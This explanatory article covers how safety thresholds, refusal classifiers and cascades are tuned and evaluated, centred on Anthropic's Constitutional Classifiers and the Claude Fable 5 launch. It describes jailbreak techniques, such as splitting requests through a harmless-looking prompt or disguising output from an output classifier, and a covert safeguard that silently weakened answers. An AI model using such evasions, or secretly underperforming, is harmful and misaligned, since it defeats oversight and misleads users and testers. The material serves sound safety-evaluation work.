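# Tuning deployment settings to meet safety requirements without overfitting the tests

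## Settings, requirements and test suites

Deployment settings are values that the developer of a deployed AI system, and sometimes its customers, can change without retraining the model. They include the score at which an automated check raises an alarm, how readily a filter blocks a request, how much randomness goes into each answer, and what an agent (a system that takes actions instead of only replying) may do without a person's approval. Developers adjust these settings until the system meets a safety requirement on a test suite, which is a fixed collection of cases with known right answers.

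A developer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the best test results will tend to keep one that scored well partly by luck. The system will then do worse in use than it did on the tests.

### Four kinds of setting

A monitor is any automated check that scores conversations or actions and raises alarms. For example, a monitor might score every conversation with a chatbot from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles an attempt to get help with breaking into computers. The developer has to pick a threshold, say 0.8, and a human reviewer sees any conversation that scores above it.

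A refusal classifier is a separate model that scores prompts or answers and blocks those above its threshold. The filters in Google's *Safety settings* rate the probability that content is unsafe, and customers who build on Google's Gemini models can set such a threshold for each of five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety filters.

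| Level | Content the filter blocks |
|---|---|
| Off | none |
| Block few | high probability of being unsafe |
| Block some | medium or high |
| Block most | low, medium or high |

Each rating is based on a score between 0 and 1, which the filter divides into four bands (the lowest is "negligible"). Google's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for its cloud customers, gives an example in which a model instructed to be as mean as possible writes five disrespectful things to tell the universe after stubbing a toe. The answer scores 0.72 for harassment, which is in the medium band, so the filter blocks it for a customer using the "block most" setting but would not for one using "block few".

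The score measures how likely content is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would think the second more severe. Cloud customers can have the filter use a severity score as well. In the older edition of Google's *Safety settings*, for its PaLM models, the filters blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe by default. For Gemini 2.5 and later, the filters are off by default because, Google says, the models are safe enough by themselves for most uses. Customers cannot adjust the built-in protections against a few harms, such as content that endangers children.

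A language model writes an answer one token at a time (a word or a piece of one), drawing each token at random from a set of candidates, and the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. If two candidates have probabilities of 73% and 27% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 88% and 12%. Customers are losing control of this setting. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature* that those two models ignore the value a customer sends, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same of that Anthropic model.

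An autonomy limit is a rule for which actions an agent may take without human approval, and for how long. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets one for medicine. It allows Doctronic's AI system to renew existing prescriptions, except those for controlled substances, but not to start new ones. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the physician reviews it afterwards. After that, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month.

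### From an aim to a requirement

A requirement to "block dangerous requests" gives a developer nothing to measure. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the British government's AI Security Institute recommends starting from the company's own usage policy and turning each prohibition into a claim about the safeguards. For example, a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyber attacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer also states which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. The requirement still has no number in it, so the next step, described in the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, is to choose a metric and set a threshold on it for a given level of risk.

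A safety requirement that a test suite can check has a measurable quantity, a limit on it, the conditions under which the limit must hold, and the confidence demanded. An invented example for a refusal classifier:

> The classifier lets through at most 2% of requests for working attack code. This holds for requests in English from users who try published jailbreaks but do not develop their own. The tests must establish it with 95% confidence.

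Without the conditions, a developer could pass by testing only blunt one-line requests. A second requirement needs to limit how many harmless requests the classifier blocks, because a classifier that blocks everything would meet the first.

Real requirements are often incomplete. The Doctronic agreement names several quantities, such as the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks for them. Utah's later agreement with Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, specifies the quantity, the limit and the conditions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and on more than 99% of the next 1,000. The published terms don't include a confidence level, which matters a good deal with samples of this size.

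### What moving a threshold trades

Take a monitor that screens a million conversations, ten of them harmful. Its false negative rate, the share of harmful cases it lets through, is 10%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 0.05%. Statisticians lay out the results in a confusion matrix:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (10) | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless (999,990) | 500 | 999,490 |

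Each error rate is calculated from one row. The false negative rate is 1 in 10, so recall (one minus that rate) is 90%. The false positive rate is 0.05%, which is 500 false alarms among the harmless conversations. But the reviewer sees only the "alarm" column, where 9 of 509 conversations are harmful, or fewer than 2%. Perfect recall would raise that only to 10 of 510. For about half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall about fiftyfold, to roughly 0.001%.

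The cause is the base rate, the share of harmful cases in the traffic. Computer security had this problem long before chatbots did. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector because attacks are so rare. The effect is strong even when attacks are not very rare. In an example from UT Austin's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, 1% of traffic is hostile and the detector correctly classifies 90% of both hostile and benign traffic, yet about 92% of its alarms are false. People who get that many false alarms may ignore the detector or switch it off.

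Raising the monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful conversations through. Plotting recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, from one that flags everything to one that flags nothing, gives a curve, and choosing a threshold picks one point on it. Only a better classifier moves the curve itself. If no point on the curve meets the limits on both misses and false alarms, tuning the threshold cannot meet them, although a small test suite may make it seem otherwise.

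### How far to trust a measured rate

Suppose a classifier misses 10 of 200 harmful test cases. The measured false negative rate is 5%, but another 200 cases from the same source would probably have given a different count. If the cases are independent random draws, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method, uses this distribution to find the true rates compatible with the count. Here it gives 2.4% to 9.0% at 95% confidence, which is a wide range for a requirement with a limit of 2% or 3%.

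A clean result leaves room for failures too. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that a clean run fails to rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A system that passes 200 test cases without a miss could still have a true miss rate of 1.5%. To support a limit of 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 cases with no misses.

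In Utah's case, four disagreements between the physicians and the system in 250 requests make 98.4% agreement, which passes the 98% mark. But with four disagreements, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 3.6% (a one-sided bound at 95% confidence). The physicians could disagree with the system at most once in 250 requests for the result to show, at the same confidence, that the true rate is below 2%.

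### The best of fifty settings

Suppose a developer now compares fifty settings instead of testing just one. The settings might be fifty wordings of a monitor's instructions, each with a true miss rate of 5% on harmful cases. The developer tests each on 200 harmful cases and keeps the one with the fewest misses.

Each setting should miss 10 cases on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 3.1$. The chance that a given setting misses four or fewer is

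$$P(X \le 4) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{200-k} \approx 0.026.$$

That is unlikely for one setting, but the chance that it happens for at least one of fifty is $1 - (1-0.026)^{50}$, or about 74%. The same calculation for the other counts shows that the winner will most often have four misses, and 3.8 on average. Its measured miss rate is therefore about 2%, although its true rate is 5%.

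If the requirement allows 3%, any one of these settings would pass by luck about one time in eight, but the best of the fifty would pass 99.9% of the time. A confidence interval around the best setting's result does not correct for this, because its stated coverage holds only for a setting picked before the test. In about 37% of such comparisons, the best setting misses three cases or fewer, and the whole 95% interval then lies below the true rate.

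The calculation assumes that the fifty counts are independent, as if each setting were tested on its own random draw of 200 cases. Developers usually run every candidate on the same cases, so the candidates tend to fail on the same hard ones. Their counts then rise and fall together, and selecting the best count benefits less from luck. Fifty thresholds on a single score are an extreme example, because any case missed at a low threshold is also missed at every higher one. The 2% figure is therefore close to the worst that fifty equal candidates can produce.

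If the developer fixed the list of fifty candidates in advance, a simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them, which means requiring 99.9% confidence for each. With four misses in 200, the upper bound on the winner's miss rate then rises from 4.5% to 7.2%, which is above the true rate of 5%. This correction is valid whether or not the counts are independent, but it gives a looser bound than new data would.

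### Three reasons a tuned system disappoints

Testing on new data requires separate sets of labelled cases for separate purposes. A model learns from the training set. The developer uses the calibration set to choose a setting, such as the threshold or the best of the fifty wordings, and keeps the holdout set out of every choice so that it can be used to check the result. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, explains that this check is valid because the predictor is independent of the holdout cases. In the example, the 200 cases used in the contest are a calibration set. On a holdout set of 200 other cases, the winner should again miss about ten, and the developer would learn that nothing has improved.

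Adaptive overfitting is harder to deal with than luck in selection, which is the easiest of the three causes. It arises when a developer uses results on a test set to guide the next choice and then judges that choice on the same set. For instance, the developer might read the missed cases, reword the monitor's instructions to catch them, and run the test again. A holdout set consulted after every revision has in effect become a calibration set. There is no list of fifty candidates to correct for, because each candidate depends on how the last one did. As Dwork and colleagues point out, the number of analyses someone might have run if the data had come out differently can grow exponentially.

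Distribution shift, a difference between the cases tested and the cases met in use, would remain even if every choice were clean. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, show how to tell it from the other causes. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had compared image classifiers for almost a decade, so heavy overfitting to its test images seemed likely. The team built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as it could, and split the change in a model's error rate into parts:

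$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the error rates on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the true error rates on the populations of images from which those sets were drawn. The first bracket includes any effect of fitting choices to the old test set, by selection or by adaptation. The second is distribution shift, and the last is sampling error in the new set.

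Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 new images, sampling error could account for about one point. The newer models, which had been through more rounds of tuning, lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking of the models barely changed. If overfitting explained the rest of the drop, the newer models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to the original levels.

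This is reassuring about overfitting, at least for image classifiers, but worrying about shift, because a careful attempt to repeat one procedure on one source of photographs still lowered accuracy by more than ten points. That drop occurred even though nobody chose the photographs to defeat the classifiers. People who want a model's help with an attack look for requests that will get past its safeguards. They drop the phrasings that fail, and they keep and share one that works, so a classifier that misses 2% of a test suite may miss nearly every request in a form the suite did not contain. Adding more cases of the old kind narrows the confidence interval around that 2% but does not bring the estimate closer to the miss rate in use. The AI Security Institute expects new methods of evasion to appear during deployment and more people to try them. It proposes that developers keep measuring after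 release, for example by paying outsiders for jailbreaks they find, and change the safeguards or the deployment when the estimated risk becomes unacceptable.

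## How Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cut false refusals

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses refusal classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An early version of these Constitutional Classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot. A version from the end of 2025 refused 0.05%. In between, Anthropic changed the training data, the thresholds, the system's design and the range of content it blocks, so thresholds explain only part of the difference.

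### From a written list to training data

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a plain-English list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the allowed categories include high-school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking, and the forbidden ones include acquiring or producing the most tightly controlled chemicals. A language model with no training to refuse then writes requests and answers in every category. Each example takes its label from its category, so nobody has to collect and label real attacks. The team makes more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds harmless material from contractors.

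Two classifiers, both language models, learn from this data. The input classifier scores how likely the prompt is to be harmful. After each token of the answer, the output classifier uses the text so far to score how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. When the score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer, but by then the user has seen the beginning. In a simulation with 10,000 attacks, that beginning was already harmful in 117 cases.

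Adding data generated from the list of allowed content improved robustness to attacks by over 40%, even though the classifiers already had the contractors' harmless examples. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry gives both high scores, so the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid refusing students, and more attacks get through. In early experiments, the team also reduced false refusals by finding topics that one version refused too often, adding them to the allowed list and retraining. Unlike changing the threshold, this improves the whole curve of recall against false positives.

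### The prototype and the tuned version

The version that refused 44% of traffic was a prototype that the team had tuned for robustness. Anthropic then invited 405 people to red-team it, or try to break through its defenses, for rewards of up to $15,000, and 183 actively took part. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a domain, because someone without expertise would need help with many steps to make a weapon. In roughly 4,700 hours they submitted 113 reports. None described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions past the classifiers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One seemed to, but it relied on a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, and changing the threshold would not have fixed that bug.

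A system that refuses nearly half of all traffic ought to be hard to break, so this is weak evidence about one that people would want to use. The tuned version had smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. To set its thresholds, the team tried combinations for the two classifiers and kept the one that blocked the most synthetic jailbreaks within three limits on false refusals:

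- at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals than the unguarded model on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations
- at most 5% refusals on single-question conversations from WildChat
- at most 5 points more refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse

The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks on automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and increased compute use by 23.7%.

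The team chose the thresholds on WildChat and OR-Bench and then checked them on different conversations, so the refusal figure comes from a proper holdout set. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes the 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals as not statistically significant. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a classifier can only add refusals, and 0.38% of the 5,000 conversations is 19. If the team scored the same conversations and answers with and without the classifiers, those 19 are a direct count of the refusals the classifiers added, and the 95% confidence interval for the rise is 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points.

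The average also understates the problem for chemists. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. They blocked 3.4% of chemistry conversations from WildChat, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused.

It is less clear whether the attack figure is independent of the threshold tuning. The "held-out" set contained 5,681 attacks built with techniques absent from the training data, but Sharma and colleagues do not mention leaving them out when they chose the thresholds. Any effect is probably small, because adjusting two thresholds leaves little room to overfit thousands of attacks, although these attacks all target the same ten questions and so provide less evidence than 5,681 independent cases would. The larger doubt about the figure is that none of the attacks could change in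 response to a refusal.

The drop in refusals from 44% to 0.38% also can't be credited to tuning alone, because the prototype's constitution covered more than chemical weapons. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's constitution, the system refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, which is the fairer comparison. It also blocked more of a sample of the red-teamers' prompts than the prototype did, but the red-teamers had written those prompts to attack the prototype, and nobody had yet tried to break the new system.

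### Testing with people who adapt

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. Participants had to get it to answer eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got through at least one question and who together spent about 3,700 hours trying. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four who finished needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average.

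A fixed test suite measures the miss rate, while red-teaming gives an idea of how much work an attacker needs to find a reusable miss. The classifiers in the public challenge stayed the same all week, and an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would learn that only by trying the instructions. But participants had only a week, while someone planning a weapon may have months.

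Results of this kind apply to the version that people attacked. The classifiers Anthropic deployed in May 2025 were smaller than those in the challenge and had a lower target false positive rate. Anthropic acknowledged that they might therefore be less robust than the challenge implied, and it ran further red-teaming on the versions it was about to release.

The attackers' findings did shape later versions. Anthropic used techniques from its internal red-teaming of prototypes in the synthetic attacks of the 2025 paper. British and American government testers then attacked several versions, before and after release, and found universal jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), one of these led the company to restructure the system instead of patching that one attack. To respond faster, Anthropic generates synthetic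 jailbreaks that resemble a newly discovered one and trains a new classifier on them. Only another round of red-teaming can then show whether the classifier stops new attacks.

### Reading the whole exchange

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report two weaknesses of the older design. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it in pieces through a harmless-looking prompt. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the output classifier, which never saw the prompt.

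The replacement is an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt, then keeps scoring the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. The team used an existing input classifier as the exchange classifier, without special training. It took 50% more compute to run than the older pair because the output classifier it replaced was a smaller model.

To bring the cost down, the team turned to a cascade, in which a cheap check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the first cascade, the cheap check was another language model, about a third of the size. The final system uses a linear probe, which reads the internal activations of the guarded model, the numbers it computes anyway while producing an answer. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds them up:

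$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b).$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are the learned values, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The system smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not raise an alarm. In an example with Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

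When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Each $z$ is a log-odds score, which is zero at a probability of 50%. If the probe puts the probability of harm at 90% and the classifier at 20%, the combined score corresponds to about 64%. The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, their scores agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers did.

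The experiments behind this design used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used in training. The team chose the weight for each pair of classifiers by minimising attack success on those same exchanges, which made them a calibration set. Tuning the weights seems to have made little difference, since equal weights did nearly as well.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

In a cascade, the first threshold limits missed attacks and the second limits false positives. In the cascade with two language models, the team set the first threshold low enough that the first classifier, which takes less compute, flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. They set the second so that the second classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations if used alone.

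The first threshold can be loose because a false alarm there costs some computing and a short delay, not a refusal. In the final system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused 0.05%. It therefore refused about 0.9% of the exchanges that the probe had escalated, or one in 110:

$$0.055 \times 0.009 \approx 0.0005.$$

If the probe had blocked everything above its threshold, it would have refused 5.5% of traffic.

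Misses behave differently, because a harmful exchange gets through if either stage passes it. Suppose the first stage misses a share $m_1$ of harmful exchanges and the second would miss a share $m_2$ if it saw them all. The cascade's miss rate then lies between two limits:

$$\max(m_1, m_2) \;\le\; m \;\le\; m_1 + m_2.$$

The cascade's miss rate reaches its lower limit when one stage misses only exchanges that the other also misses, and its upper limit when the stages never miss the same exchange. If the stages miss independently, the rate is $m_1 + m_2 - m_1 m_2$. For example, a first stage that misses 1% and a second that misses 4% together miss 4.96%. If the developer tightens the first threshold until the first stage misses 10%, the cascade misses at least 10%, however good the second stage is.

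At fixed thresholds, adding a first stage never reduces misses. It can still improve the system overall, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. When the stages make different mistakes, a loose first stage screens out many harmless exchanges that the second would have flagged, but few harmful ones. With fewer false flags, the developer can lower the second threshold to catch more attacks. But they tested this on a fixed set of prompts, and warn that the gain may disappear if attackers learn to get past the first stage. In the final system, an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the classifier.

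A cascade uses an average of $c_1 + f c_2$ compute, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the compute each stage uses and $f$ is the share of traffic that reaches the second. If $c_2$ is 1, the cascade with two language models has $c_1 \approx 1/3$ and $f \approx 0.1$, so it uses about 0.43, more than three-quarters of it in the first stage. With a first-stage probe that uses almost no compute and $f = 0.055$, the total is about 0.055. This is roughly an eighth as much, which agrees with the saving that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report between the two systems.

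Anthropic's headline figure is a reduction in compute of about 40 times relative to the single exchange classifier, which used the most compute of any design it tried. The reduction is about 29 times relative to the older pair of classifiers. Newer models and more efficient software also contributed, cutting the compute for the second-stage classifier alone to a third.

### How good the evidence is

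Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put four systems through red-teaming. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got a system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
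| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The refusal rates are the best-supported figures here. The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without acting on it. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 conversations would have contained two or three refusals, too few to measure the rate well. The figure counts all refusals, including any correct ones, but almost all traffic is harmless.

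In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. Most of that drop has little to do with the new design. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt the older pair of classifiers for this comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. They had set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a much stricter limit than those of 2025, and had trained it on a different constitution. The exchange classifier then roughly halved refusals. The final system refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier does, in return for a very large saving in computing. (The rates come from different weeks and different Claude models, so small differences between them mean little.)

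The robustness figures are more relevant than the 4.4% from synthetic prompts because they come from people who adapted their attacks, but they rest on very few vulnerabilities. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would produce one or none about half the time. The results are therefore some evidence that the final system is more robust than the older pair, but hardly any evidence that it is more robust than the cascade it replaced.

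Even this treats attempts as independent, but in practice an attacker refines one idea over many attempts. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between the exchange classifier's test and the tests of the two cascades.

Some attackers are stronger than bounty hunters. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models, although nobody in the programme had found one that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on every question. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

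Anthropic has since automated its own red-teaming. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, it compared the automated system with human entries to its bounties, using eight questions on each of three generations of production classifiers for biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 cases and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. A classifier that withstands human attacks for 30 hours may therefore fail much sooner against an attacker with a similar tool. The same tool also makes it practical for a developer to attack each new version after changing a threshold, instead of relying on results from the previous version.

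## The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

By the end of 2025, Anthropic's classifiers blocked very little traffic, partly because they covered only a narrow range of weapons questions. For Claude Fable 5, launched on June 9, 2026, the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Over the next five months, it narrowed some of these blocks and widened others.

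### Launching with a wide margin

Fable 5 was the first publicly available model in Mythos, Anthropic's most capable class. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

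Biology had the broadest block. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had stopped only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and it was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without having been explicitly trained for the task. The same skill could help someone develop a gene therapy or a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries going to Opus 4.8.

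Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier is set to block. Basic decision theory explains why a developer might want one. Suppose that a request has probability $p$ of being harmful, that letting a harmful request through costs $L_m$, and that blocking a harmless one costs $L_b$. Blocking is the better choice when

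$$p\,L_m > (1-p)\,L_b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L_b}{L_b + L_m}.$$

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false block, the developer should block any request with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests blocked just above that threshold will be harmless. Misses do more harm when the model is more capable, which lowers the threshold. Fallbacks also lower it, because the user still gets an answer. If a fallback is a tenth as bad as a refusal, the threshold drops to about one in ten thousand. Nobody can put exact figures on these harms, and a classifier's score is rarely an exact probability, but developers can still use the formula to tell which way the threshold should move.

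The 5% figure is a share of sessions, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a fallback, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. Real fallbacks are much less evenly spread, since a biologist would have encountered them constantly and most other people would rarely have seen one.

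Independent tests suggest how this affected scientists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so the safeguards must have blocked more than a third of the questions.

Fallbacks lowered performance less on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for agents. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of tasks were diverted. Those tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the five-point gap is only a rough measure of how much a fallback lowers the pass rate.

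### Safeguards that users could not see

Anthropic disclosed another safeguard in the system card, a long safety document published with the model. When the safeguard detected a request about developing frontier language models, it weakened the answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Researchers objected within hours, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the safeguard "secret sabotage".

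Anthropic reversed the policy within days. In the explanation quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one can be narrower, so the company could ship it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal.

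The original argument has some merit, because an attacker who sees each block can reword the request until it gets through, so a visible classifier has to block more of the content close to what it is meant to stop. But hiding the block also kept harmless users from noticing and reporting mistakes, which made it harder to check that false positives were rare. It would also have misled anyone testing the model, since a deliberately weakened answer looks like a lack of ability. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

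### The June suspension and the new classifier

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and had written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

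Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall such a widely used model, and that holding every developer to that standard would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. This is good evidence that the researchers' results gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, because the comparison covers only the tasks in the report.

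The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how much more often.

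A 99% block rate on one known technique is weak evidence about variants nobody has tested. Anthropic trained the classifier after reading the report, so the result is closer to a score on training data than to one on a holdout set. But Anthropic targeted the behaviour, not just one way of asking for it, so the classifier may well stop some variants too. To find out how many, the company could write many variants, train on some and test on the rest, and then have red-teamers attack the classifier.

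Anthropic has arguments for the safeguards that do not depend on the 99% figure. It argues that many jailbreaks get only slightly past the classifier's boundary, where the safety margin makes the requests they unblock very unlikely to be harmful. It considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be of this minor kind. Besides using the classifiers, the company trains the model to decline dangerous requests, controls who gets access, and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. It now keeps traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

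The margin is a good defence against narrow jailbreaks, but it would not stop a universal one, which can get even a plainly harmful request through. Before launch, an outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, though the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

The value of the other layers depends on whether they miss the same attacks as the classifier. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of attacks and later monitoring misses 10%. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks escape both, but if monitoring misses everything the classifier missed, 1% do. Monitoring may also detect an attack too late to prevent the harm.

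Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". An outside check is stronger evidence than the company's own opinion, but the same praise for both versions doesn't show that the new one is better. Anthropic gave no miss rates from these tests.

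### Four categories of cyber request

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. "Dual use" refers to work that can help attackers as well as defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | block all |
| High-risk dual use | simulated attacks on a client's systems, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
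| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, security training | allow, although the margin will catch some |

This list is a much better safety requirement than "block dangerous cyber requests", because a tester can use it to sort cases and measure a block rate for each category. It also separates blocks on low-risk dual use, which are mostly a deliberate tradeoff for the safety margin, from blocks on benign work, which are mistakes. A single false positive rate would combine the two. But the list doesn't set numerical limits or a confidence level, so a tester who had measured all four rates still could not say whether the classifier passed.

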